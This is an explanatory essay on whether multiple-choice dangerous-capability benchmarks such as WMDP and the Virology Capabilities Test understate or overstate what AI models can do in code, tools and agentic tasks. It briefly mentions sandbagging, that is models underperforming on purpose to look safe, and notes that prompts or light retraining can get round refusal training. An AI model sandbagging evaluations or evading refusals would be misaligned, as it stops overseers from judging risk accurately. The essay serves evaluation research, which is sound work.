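# Do question-answering tests miss dangerous capabilities that AI models show only in code, images or actions?

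## How question-answering tests are used to judge whether a model is dangerous

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help a person make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. AI companies run these tests on a new model before they release it, and governments and specialist groups run their own. The tests focus mostly on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

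Many of the tests are question-answering tests, in which the model gives a short answer to a question and a program or a grader marks it. For the same kind of question, the model may either pick from listed options (multiple-choice) or answer in its own words (open-ended). Other tests give the model a job to do, such as writing a working program, and score the result. People disagree about how much the question-answering tests miss, and this matters because companies act on the scores.

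AI companies follow written rules that tie test results to safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update*, the company treats GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and has put matching safeguards on both. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 System Card* describes the company's decision, made after testing, to release the model with one of the sets of safeguards defined in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 & Claude Mythos 5.1 System Card* (2026) covers two versions of a single underlying model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. Test results can therefore help determine whether a biologist's request is answered or refused.

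### From a question to a score

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, put every question to a model in one fixed layout. Here is a harmless item set out the same way:

> The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.
>
> Which part of a plant cell captures the energy of sunlight?
>
> A. Nucleus
>
> B. Mitochondrion
>
> C. Chloroplast
>
> D. Cell wall
>
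> Answer:

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. After "Answer:", the evaluator's program compares the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and records the most likely one as the model's choice. Suppose the correct answer is C, and the model gives 68% to C, 21% to B, 4% to A, 3% to D and the rest to other tokens. The item earns one point. It would also earn one point if C led B by only 35% to 34%, because the program ignores the margin.

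Evaluators can also let the model write out its reasoning first and then extract the letter from the finished text. The choice of method matters when a model refuses to answer. A program that compares the four letters always produces a letter, but one that searches the finished text finds none in a refusal. Unless the evaluator corrects for this, the program marks the item wrong, as if the model had not known the answer.

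The way refusals are counted can change a model's score greatly. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI ran Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when an older Claude model retried the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

The score for the whole test is its accuracy, the number of right answers divided by the number of questions. With four options a blind guesser gets 25%, so the scale really starts there. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its accuracy will be about *k* + (1 − *k*)/4. GPT-4, an OpenAI model that Li and colleagues used as their upper bound, got 51.8% on their cybersecurity questions. By this formula it knew about 36% of the answers. (The formula is crude, since a model that can rule out two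 of the options will do better than one in four on the remainder.)

To judge from a percentage score whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to compare the score with a reference point, usually a threshold fixed in advance or the score of human experts on the same questions. Li and colleagues suggested a modest use for a threshold, in which a model that scores above it would go on to fuller testing, for example by biosecurity experts who try to get dangerous help out of it.

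### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) test measures hazardous knowledge indirectly, because a public test with hazardous answers could help attackers. Li and colleagues therefore asked about knowledge close to the dangerous kind: an earlier step towards it, a neighbouring topic, or one component. Academics and technical consultants outlined how an attacker might use a language model at each stage of an attack, then wrote questions that an attacker would run into. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality, and the team removed anything that experts flagged as sensitive. WMDP is also used to measure how well "unlearning" works, which is the attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a trained model.

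The first release of WMDP had 4,157 questions: 1,520 in biology, 412 in chemistry and 2,225 in cybersecurity. Evaluators now use a set of 3,668, the number given in the *WMDP* entry of Inspect Evals, a British government library of AI evaluations. That set has 1,273 in biology, 408 in chemistry and 1,987 in cybersecurity.

To check how well the public questions work as a proxy for more hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on 122 biology questions they had removed from the set as too sensitive. Each model did about as well on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge, though it comes from two fairly small models. The withheld questions were also multiple-choice, so the check doesn't show whether a model that knows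 the answers could use them.

The cybersecurity part comes closest to practical work. Nearly half of its questions in the first release (1,090 of 2,225) require the model to interpret low-level machine code, program functions or captured network traffic. But the model still answers by choosing a letter, so a correct answer about what a piece of code does doesn't show that the model can write a working program.

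A common objection to the biology part is that would-be weapon makers lack materials and equipment more than they lack knowledge. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may loosen those limits, and that some kinds of knowledge help people get round them. This seems a fair reason to measure knowledge, but a weaker reason to measure only knowledge.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

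SecureBio, a group that works on preventing pandemics, built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT, 2025) to measure the know-how that virologists pick up in the lab and rarely write down. The test has 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that each question describes an experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without either side knowing the other's names, and SecureBio removed any that a non-expert could answer by searching the web.

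The VCT usually uses a multiple-response format. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used the VCT in a trial with people new to biology, describes a format in which the model sees between four and ten statements and has to identify all the correct ones. A baking question in this format might show a photograph of a flat loaf, give the recipe, and list six possible explanations, two of them right. A model would get the point only if it picked exactly those two. This makes guessing far less useful than on WMDP, because tossing a coin for each statement would give the right answer one time in 16 with four statements and one time in 1,024 with ten.

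The experts scored 22.1%, which is well above guessing on this test, though it would be below guessing on a four-option test. Each expert got questions matched to their declared specialities. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, the leading model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to their specialities.

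o3 beat the experts at matching an answer key that records what a few virologists agreed on for each question. SecureBio thinks that individual experts often miss this consensus, while a model trained on writings from across the field is good at finding it. The group also noticed a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key, so the key may sometimes be wrong. The test also covers only a single exchange, a limit that Cai points out in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work. The 94% figure is a result about written advice, and the comparison required no lab work from the experts or the model.

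### Where current models stand

Scores on both tests have risen considerably since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% on the VCT, higher than any expert who had taken the test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a score of 67.4% for Grok 4.6, which was released in August. xAI ran that test itself, so the two scores may not be strictly comparable.

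On WMDP, Grok 4.6 scored 90.0% in biology, 85.3% in chemistry and 90.1% in cybersecurity. In the original paper, GPT-4 scored 81.6%, 59.7% and 51.8%. Scores now have little room to rise, and small differences near the top mean little. Grok 4.6's predecessor scored 90.9% in biology, but the drop to 90.0% could easily be chance, because with 1,273 questions and accuracy near 90%, sampling error alone exceeds 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

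Evaluators call a test "saturated" when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their results no longer distinguish them. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated quickly, with the VCT an exception. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), writing for the think tank RAND, similarly concluded in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks no longer yield information, but a harder group still separates models.

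A high score doesn't automatically lead a company to judge its model dangerous, either. Grok 4.6's VCT score is about three times the expert average, yet xAI concluded that the model was below its own safety thresholds for dual-use knowledge (knowledge that serves both good and harmful ends). OpenAI, as described above, puts its current models in the "High" category for biology. The companies' rules differ, and so do the models, but it would still be hard to predict the decision from the test score alone.

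### Why evaluators like these tests, and what they can get wrong

Question-answering tests are popular because they are easy to rerun and their results are easy to compare. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to write, or about $50 a question, but anyone can now run it for the price of the computing, and the marking is automatic. Evaluators can give a new model exactly the same test they gave last year's, which is how SecureBio can run a public dashboard covering nine companies' models over more than three years. SecureBio also had three of its scientists spend about 22 hours talking to GPT-5.5 and write up their impressions. That probably taught them things no quiz would, but another group could not repeat the exercise exactly and get a comparable score.

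Questions are also safer to publish than tasks because the writers can leave out the most dangerous material, which both WMDP and the VCT omit. Evaluators then have to infer what a model could do with that material from how it handles something milder.

To test actions directly, evaluators use an agent, which is a language model that can use tools, see the results and act again over many steps. Software called a scaffold gives the model its tools, memory and repeated attempts. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* distinguishes what models know from what they can do. In one of its tasks, the agent writes code for a laboratory robot that moves liquids, and the scaffold provides a programming environment and a simulator of the robot.

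A fast typist may hesitate when asked which letter sits to the right of V on the keyboard, though she hits that key correctly hundreds of times a day. A written quiz on keyboard layout would therefore underrate her. A language model's non-verbal competence is ability of this kind, which shows in what the model makes or does, such as working code, images, genetic sequences or tool use, rather than in its answers to questions. Code counts even though it is text, because a program can be fluent and still fail to run.

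An evaluation can mislead a company into calling a capable model safe. This may happen because the ability is non-verbal, the evaluator counted refusals as ignorance, the model underperformed on purpose (known as sandbagging), or elicitation was poor. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. Companies do make some of that effort. OpenAI runs its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting, and xAI generally switches off its production safeguards when it measures biological and chemical abilities.

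Question-answering tests can also make an incapable model look dangerous. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many of their biology questions came from open-access papers that models had probably seen in training, so a model may have memorised an answer without understanding it. Even a model with real knowledge may be unable to combine what it knows in the right order. Wrongly calling a model dangerous deprives legitimate users of help with ordinary research, while wrongly calling one safe could allow an attack that safeguards would have prevented.

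Zhang and colleagues accept that a test with one question and one reply could overestimate or underestimate what people can achieve with a model. Li and colleagues think a model that does badly on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while one that does well may still be harmless. A company relies on this inference from low scores when it clears a model. The inference assumes that nobody could do the dangerous thing without the knowledge in the questions, and that a model with that knowledge would have shown it when asked.

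## The argument: what a wrong answer can and cannot show about ability

Linguists and psychologists had to infer what people know from what they do long before anyone tested AI models. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. People who know a language still make false starts, break grammatical rules and change course mid-sentence when they talk, so these errors don't show a lack of knowledge.

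Psychologists have since used the distinction to compare very different minds, and Firestone (2020) argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that AI researchers should use it too. In one of Firestone's examples, babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry that they will fall. This may be because babies have poor control of their hands, rather than because they don't know that unsupported objects fall. Researchers therefore tried a test in which babies only had to watch a puppet show. Some objects in the show rested on a surface and others floated, and the babies stared measurably longer at the floating ones, as if surprised.

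Ruling out other explanations for a failure can also help confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract could explain that. Researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Since signing doesn't depend on the vocal tract, his failure makes it much more likely that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn a human language.

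Some obstacles to showing an ability are specific to language models. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) mention the format of the prompt, the length of the text and restrictions on the form of the answer. A model may be unable to reply in the format a test demands, even when it gives the right answer the highest probability. An answer may also be marked wrong because of ambiguous wording, a one-off glitch in the generated text or a marking program that misreads it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists these causes and recommends judging ability only from patterns across many similar items.

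### What it means to say a model is able

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) use the distinction to define capability in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* On their account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries. These conditions include the prompt, the text-generation settings and the software around the model.

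Here, a model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. The word implies nothing about intentions. Harding and Sharadin suggest a check. Suppose a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model replies 57. If the model is adding, its reply should change when 23 is changed to 24, but not when the question is reworded as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that replied 57 because the user had told it to answer 57 to every question would fail the first part of the check.

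Most of the argument about low scores follows from the words "some set". An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, but to show that it lacks the ability, the evaluator would have to rule out every set, including prompts and tools nobody has thought of yet.

The definition also determines how to treat refusals. Claude Fable 5 got two very different scores on GPQA Diamond because its refusals were counted in two ways. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, an evaluator would instead discard the questions the model didn't attempt and score the rest, but would be wary of any conclusion if the model attempted only a narrow range. Harding and Sharadin argue that training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly changes how often it tries, not its underlying ability. Their evidence is that a little further training undoes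 the refusals and that suitable prompts get round them.

They acknowledge a difficult case for this account. If refusal training were so effective that nothing could ever get the model to try, most people would say it had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They suggest amending the account to require that trying be a practical option for the model. The case is still hypothetical, since prompts can still defeat safety training.

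Reliable success isn't always evidence of ability either. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, who sorts genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He might get every vase right because he has seen them all before with their labels, or because the forgeries in the sample happen to be in worse condition. Both kinds of success occur in language models. GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of cause-and-effect questions, and an earlier model, BERT, did well on tests of logical inference partly by checking how many words the premise and conclusion shared.

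Whether memorisation matters for safety depends on what the model has memorised. If an attacker needs one particular fact, a memorised answer does as much harm as one the model understands. But memorising WMDP's answers gives a model only milder substitutes for the dangerous facts, and these are of little use to an attacker.

### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers show how far a score can drift from ability. Let *c* be the share of questions for which the model has the competence, *e* the chance that the format lets this competence through, *w* the chance that the model tries, and *g* the chance of guessing right. The probability of a right answer that comes from ability is

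*p* = *c* × *e* × *w*

and the expected score is

score = *p* + (1 − *p*)*g*.

This is the earlier formula for correcting WMDP scores for guessing, with *p* in place of the share of answers the model "knew". So the earlier formula measured only the knowledge that showed in the model's test answers.

Suppose we test one model with *c* = 0.8 in three ways. On the multiple-choice test, *w* is 1 because comparing the model's probabilities for the letters always gives an answer.

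| Test | *e* | *w* | *g* | Score | Corrected for guessing | Wrong answers per 100 | Wrong despite competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 64 | 44 |
| Multiple-choice | 0.7 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 33 | 18 |
| Code | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 32 | 12 |

The multiple-choice and code scores are almost identical, but 11 of the 67 points in multiple-choice are lucky guesses. The open-ended test makes the same model look about half as able. In that test the model gets 64 questions in 100 wrong, and it had the competence to answer 44 of them, so most of its wrong answers say nothing about what it lacks. In the code test, only 12 of the 32 failures are of this kind. (Nothing guarantees that code lets more through. A code test with a broken programming environment might have an *e* of 0.2.)

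An evaluator sees only the score but usually knows *g*. Rearranging the formula gives *p* = (score − *g*)/(1 − *g*), which for the multiple-choice test is (0.67 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.56. Since *c* = *p*/(*e* × *w*) and neither *e* nor *w* can be greater than 1, *c* must be at least 0.56. The evaluator can find this lower bound without knowing *e* or *w*, but needs both to find an upper bound. The open-ended score of 0.36 is compatible with any competence from 0.36 to 1. Similarly, GPT-4's corrected score of 36% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP means that it could answer at least about that share of the questions, but sets no limit on how many more it might have answered in another format.

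The lower bound can still be too high. If the model can usually rule out two of the four options, *g* is closer to 0.5 and the corrected score falls from 0.56 to 0.34. Memorised answers and shortcuts like Kevin's raise *p* without any underlying competence, and a short test adds sampling error.

Evaluators can raise *e* and *w* through prompting without changing *c*. Harding and Sharadin think worked examples in the prompt help partly by getting the model to attempt the right task, which raises *w*. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying, which raises *e* in this illustration.

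### Why a low score sets no upper limit

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe the same asymmetry from a policy perspective in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capabilities but not upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out the model's best performance. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model may turn failure into success. They cite a hacking test on which one model failed nearly every item, then solved most of them after another team built it a better scaffold. A model can also learn from material in the conversation, so one that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task might pick up what it is missing along the way.

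This is logically right, but Barnett and Thiergart go a little further and say that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. Whether it is depends on the evaluation. Nim's failure at sign language is fairly strong evidence about chimpanzees because his teachers had ruled out the most plausible other explanation. Likewise, if an evaluator had good reason to think that *e* × *w* was at least 0.9, a corrected score of 0.09 would mean that *c* was no more than about 0.1. Such a reason is hard to get, because an evaluator can count refusals but would find it much harder to show that no better prompt or tool exists.

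Barnett and Thiergart also concede that if the worry is people using a model to cause harm, only the abilities that people can bring out matter. Evaluators who are better at this than any likely attacker could treat the most they can bring out as a practical upper limit on what an attacker could. Evaluators can probably outdo amateurs, though perhaps not a hostile state, and they would also have to think of every route an attacker might take. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart judged that evaluations fell well short of this standard.

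The limit also depends on who has the model. Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect filter that blocks every harmful output. The model keeps its general ability, but the combination of model and filter lacks it. Someone who steals the model leaves the filter behind, and can then retrain the model or build new tools for it. The concession is no reason for reassurance about AI systems that act on their own against their developers' wishes, because such a system might use abilities that no human tester had brought out.

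### From answering questions to acting

In the illustration, *e* is a single number standing for everything between ability and score. Work on a different kind of test helps to break it down. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask a model what it would do or what would be right. They argue that the answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model would behave, because the agent differs from the model answering questions in its inputs, outputs, interaction with the world and internal processing.

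A question supplies the relevant facts in a few sentences, while an agent receives a stream of messages and files and has to notice which ones matter. In one example, an email announcing that the company will replace the model tomorrow sits among lunch plans, office chat and a fire-safety policy. A questioned model picks an option or writes some text, whereas an agent combines many small actions, such as running a command or opening a web page, into a long sequence. An agent also sees the result of each action and can adjust, but a questioned model usually replies once. The scaffold also changes how the model processes a task, by giving it a memory and prompting it to plan and to split the task into parts.

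Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young write about behavioural tendencies, meaning what a model is inclined to do, and they explicitly exclude tests of capability. Their conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to WMDP or the VCT, and some of it clearly doesn't apply. One of their main objections is that tests of these tendencies rely on a model to report accurately how it would behave, but a model doesn't have to predict its own behaviour to answer a question about cell biology. They also stress that small changes in wording can change a model's answers, but they accept that evaluators may be able to deal with this in many capability tests by varying the wording.

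The points about outputs and internal processing carry over much better, because their evidence is largely about ability. In one cited experiment, a model with access to tools correctly answered 27.3% of a set of questions about dates and times, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without tools. In another, a simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results come from older models, and newer ones often reason at length before answering, even without a scaffold to prompt them. A question test at a high reasoning setting therefore probably misses less than these figures suggest, though it still gives the model nothing to act on.

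Because question-answering tests leave out interaction, they could either understate or overstate what a model can do. An agent that sees an error message can fix its program, which a model limited to one reply can't do. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models become less reliable over long exchanges, partly because mistakes in earlier replies make further mistakes more likely. Even without that effect, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time and can't correct itself will complete a 30-step task only about 21% of the time, so questions about the individual steps would make it look far more capable than it is.

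### Explaining a procedure without being able to carry it out

The illustration used the same *c* for all three tests, which assumes that answering questions about a task and doing the task depend on the same ability. Zhang (2025) disputes this in *Comprehension Without Competence*. When Zhang asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 was greater than 9.11, it answered that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it described the method correctly and correctly applied it to the same two numbers. GPT-4o made the same mistake and also gave a correct explanation. Zhang argues that training a model to predict the next token gives it no way to make its explanations guide its calculations, and that larger models of the same kind will have the same fault.

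If Zhang is right, question tests overstate ability. Suppose that *c* is 0.9 for explaining a procedure and 0.3 for carrying it out, and keep the other numbers in the table the same. The multiple-choice score is then 0.72 and the code score 0.26. A company looking only at the multiple-choice score would conclude that the model was dangerous, even though it could carry out the procedure less than a third of the time.

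The claim is weaker for current systems than for the ones Zhang studied, which had no tools and no scaffold to help them reason. Zhang regards such additions as workarounds for a design flaw, which may be right, but an attacker can still use them. Some of the research Zhang reviews suggests the opposite of the claim, because models did better on reasoning problems when they wrote a program for a computer to run than when they tried to work out the answer in words. On problems like these, a written test that allows no tools would understate what the model can do.

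So the direction of the error seems to depend on whether the model can pass the procedure to something that executes it reliably, as it can with calculation and much of programming. A person has to do most laboratory bench work, so a fluent explanation is weaker evidence that anyone will get a result.

### Is it enough for scores to track ability?

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. Harding and Sharadin show how a test can fall short of this with another example about Kevin, who this time sorts only vases from the Yuan dynasty. His results are evidence of his ability to spot Ming forgeries only to the extent that the two kinds of vase are alike. WMDP's proxy questions depend on the same kind of similarity.

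Benchmark designers often give no evidence for this sort of link. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles, 53.4% gave any evidence of construct validity, and 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Another 21.1% required answers in a specific format that can itself be hard for a model, so some of the recorded failures may be formatting errors. Bean and colleagues recommend testing a model's skill with the format separately, which would give evaluators a rough estimate of part of *e*. Their review covered published research on all sorts of abilities, so companies' in-house tests for dangerous capabilities may be better or worse.

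Defenders of question tests can reply that a test is useful as long as its scores rise and fall with real ability, even if it doesn't resemble the task. Psychologists accept this kind of evidence too. Bean and colleagues list predictive validity, which concerns how well a test forecasts later performance, and criterion validity, which they describe in terms of correlation with tests of similar things. On this view it hardly matters that the open-ended test in the table gives a score of 0.36 to a model with a competence of 0.8. If *e* × *w* is 0.45 for every model, models with competences of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 will score 0.18, 0.27 and 0.36. The test ranks the models correctly, and a company could set its threshold lower. Researchers have measured how closely question tests and agent tasks correlate, and the section on code and tools covers their results.

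This is a good defence of using cheap tests to decide which models need closer study, but a weaker defence of using them to clear a model, because it depends on *e* and *w* staying roughly the same across models. Developers change how readily their models refuse, and refusals are most common on the subjects that danger tests cover. If developers train the model with a competence of 0.8 to be more cautious, so that *w* falls from 0.9 to 0.4, its score drops to 0.16, below the 0.18 of the model with half its competence. An evaluator who went by the scores would then pick the more capable model as the safer one.

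## The same question in different text formats

To check whether a test's format lowers every model's score by about the same amount, researchers can give the same models the same questions in two formats. In most of these experiments, models score higher on multiple choice, though some gain much more than others. In a few experiments, they score lower.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested five large models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 220 questions, both with and without answer options. On the fifty questions from MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge, the models scored 85.4% with options and 76.2% without, and all five did better with options. But three of the fifty referred to the options, so they made little sense without them. When Gringras excluded these three, the gap in one comparison fell from 8.8 points to 6.0. Badly converted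 questions may therefore account for some of the drop in scores on open-ended tests.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that multiple choice also raised scores on questions about the news, by an average of 11.0 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.3 for GPT-4o mini, a much weaker model. When a format helps weaker models more, it understates how far they are behind stronger ones.

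Changing the answer format can even change which model scores higher. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 calculation problems about the atmosphere. The models either picked from four options or wrote a short program to compute the answer. DeepSeek-V4-flash scored higher than GPT-5.5 when picking from options (88.1% to 80.1%) but lower when writing programs (45.8% to 53.0%). The program scores use the most lenient marking, which accepted any result within 20% of the correct value.

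Some of the drop came from faulty answer keys, which affected 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems. After correction for guessing, models scored 20 to 39 points higher on multiple choice with the full set, and 12 to 27 points higher once Ran and colleagues removed the faulty templates. Having to write a program probably explains little of the remaining gap for the stronger models, since they did about as well in code as in prose on another set of problems. The models' replies show that the answer options themselves helped. A model would often compute a wrong value, fail to find it among the options and choose the nearest one, which was correct.

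### Right answers without the question

The usual correction for guessing assumes that a model without the knowledge picks one of the four options at random, which would get about 25% right. But O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right.

They also showed three openly available models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored between 50% and 55%. Memorised answers probably don't explain this, because the training text of the highest scorer, Meta's Llama 3.3, reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP came out. All three models picked the right option on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed at random, all three would have been right on about 20.

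Shortcuts like these can badly distort the correction for guessing. One of O'Brien and colleagues' own models scored 52.8% on the full biology test. If it chose at random whenever it couldn't answer a question, its corrected score is about 37%. If it chose the longest option instead, and that was right 46% of the time, its corrected score is only about 13%.

Models probably do use knowledge to get some answers right without seeing the questions, though. One of the 405 questions asks what an enzyme does when a flu virus replicates, and the right option describes copying the virus's RNA. A model that knows some biology could work out what the question was. Throwing out all 405 therefore removes some fair questions along with the flawed ones.

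O'Brien and colleagues made two stricter versions of the test. The shortcut-resistant version is still multiple-choice but keeps only the other 868 questions. The fill-in version (researchers call the format "cloze") has 1,076 questions. It leaves out 197 that make sense only with the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an option. A program places each candidate answer after the question separately, so the options never appear side by side. It measures the probability the model assigns to that wording, adjusts for length and takes the most probable answer as the model's choice. Random guessing would still score 25% on average.

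### Models that never read the material

The stricter versions matter most when a developer wants to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They filtered text related to dual-use biology out of the training data for some of these models. The stronger filter removed between 8% and 10% of documents. The models were otherwise alike, so any difference in their biology scores should come from the missing text.

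The table gives the scores on WMDP's biology questions. The scores for the two stricter versions come from *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page where the research group EleutherAI released the models.

| Model | All questions | The 405 guessable questions | Shortcut-resistant | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
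| Stronger filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% |

After the usual correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scores 37% on the full test and the model with the stronger filter scores 20%. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that about half of the knowledge had survived the filter. But both models score lower in the fill-in format, and the filtered model does no better than chance, so its apparent knowledge depended on the multiple-choice format.

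Two further findings support taking the fill-in result as the true one. O'Brien and colleagues disturbed the filtered models' internal processing to make them answer correctly, and multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far while fill-in scores did not. They suspect that the disturbance brought out general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. They also checked whether the filtered model scored badly only because it had seen too few such questions in training. Extra training on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised its shortcut-resistant score by about 2 points, and the unfiltered model gained the same.

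But the fill-in format also lowers the scores of unfiltered models. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gets 72.4% on the full test, 64.6% on the shortcut-resistant version and 46.3% on the fill-in version. The two stricter versions use different questions, which may account for part of the drop. Fill-in scores also depend on wording, because a model that knows a fact may still assign a low probability to the test's phrasing of it. The filtered model's knowledge therefore probably lies between the two results, and a score at chance doesn't prove that it has none.

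The format also affects which safeguard looks better. Circuit breaking, an alternative to filtering, trains a finished model so that its internal processing goes wrong when dangerous topics come up. On the shortcut-resistant questions, where lower scores are safer, the unfiltered model with circuit breaking scores 29.5%, compared with 35.4% for the strongly filtered model. But the filtered model does better on the fill-in questions, scoring 24.4% to circuit breaking's 29.1%.

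Even a model that truly lacks dangerous knowledge may be able to get it from documents. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same research, describes new multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered model did little better than chance on its own, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could read the abstract without the model's help, so the extra danger may be small. Still, a test without documents measures only what the model can recall, so the inference that Li and colleagues draw from low WMDP scores is less reliable for a model that can search.

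### When options lower the score

Multiple choice can also hide ability. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family rated how urgently patients needed care. It was right in 71.7% of cases when it answered in free text but in only 55.0% when it had to choose a letter. Nearly all of the difference came from cases in which the correct answer was C and the model picked B.

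This apparently happened because the original layout combined with the model's leaning towards a particular answer, not simply because the model preferred the letter B. When the researchers assigned the letters to the answers at random, the model's score rose to 69.8%, while two other models' scores barely changed. Gringras cites earlier experiments in which reordering the options changed accuracy by between 13% and 75%. Shuffling the options takes little effort, and an evaluator who doesn't do it could mistake a layout problem for a lack of medical knowledge.

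Wrong options can mislead a model too. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) tested five commercial models on matched questions about audio recordings. In 19% of cases a model passed only with options, and in 6% it passed only without them. Another 39% earned partial credit in the open-ended version, so they count as neither a pass nor a fail. On one question that asked for a summary, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic wrong answer when it was an option. So a modest average gain from multiple choice can be the net result of many undeserved points and a smaller number of lost ones.

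Providing answer options also lowered scores on three tests in Gringras's experiment that measure behaviour rather than knowledge. The largest effect was on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. GPT-5.2 resisted it in 57.1% of replies with options and 60.0% without, while Claude Opus 4.6 resisted it in 42.1% with options and 75.0% without. GPT-5.2 therefore scored 15 points higher than Claude when options were given, but 15 points lower when they weren't. Perhaps listing the flattering answer makes models more likely to choose it. But some of the difference may come from the marking, because a program read the letters chosen in the multiple-choice format, while another language model judged the open-ended replies.

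### Refusals that a letter prevents

Refusals can make an open-ended test understate what a model knows. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this on all 3,668 WMDP questions with two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They removed the multiple-choice options and reworded the 830 questions that depended on them, changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes", for example. They asked Llama each open-ended question ten times and Qwen eight times.

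Llama refused in about 10% of its open-ended replies and Qwen in about 1%. In the multiple-choice version, refusals almost disappeared. The marking program would have detected them, because it took the model's most probable next token of any kind, and a refusal would have shown up as something other than an answer letter. Multiple-choice accuracy was about the same on questions a model mostly refused in open-ended form as on those it never refused, and in some subjects it was higher on the refused questions. The models evidently had the knowledge they declined to state.

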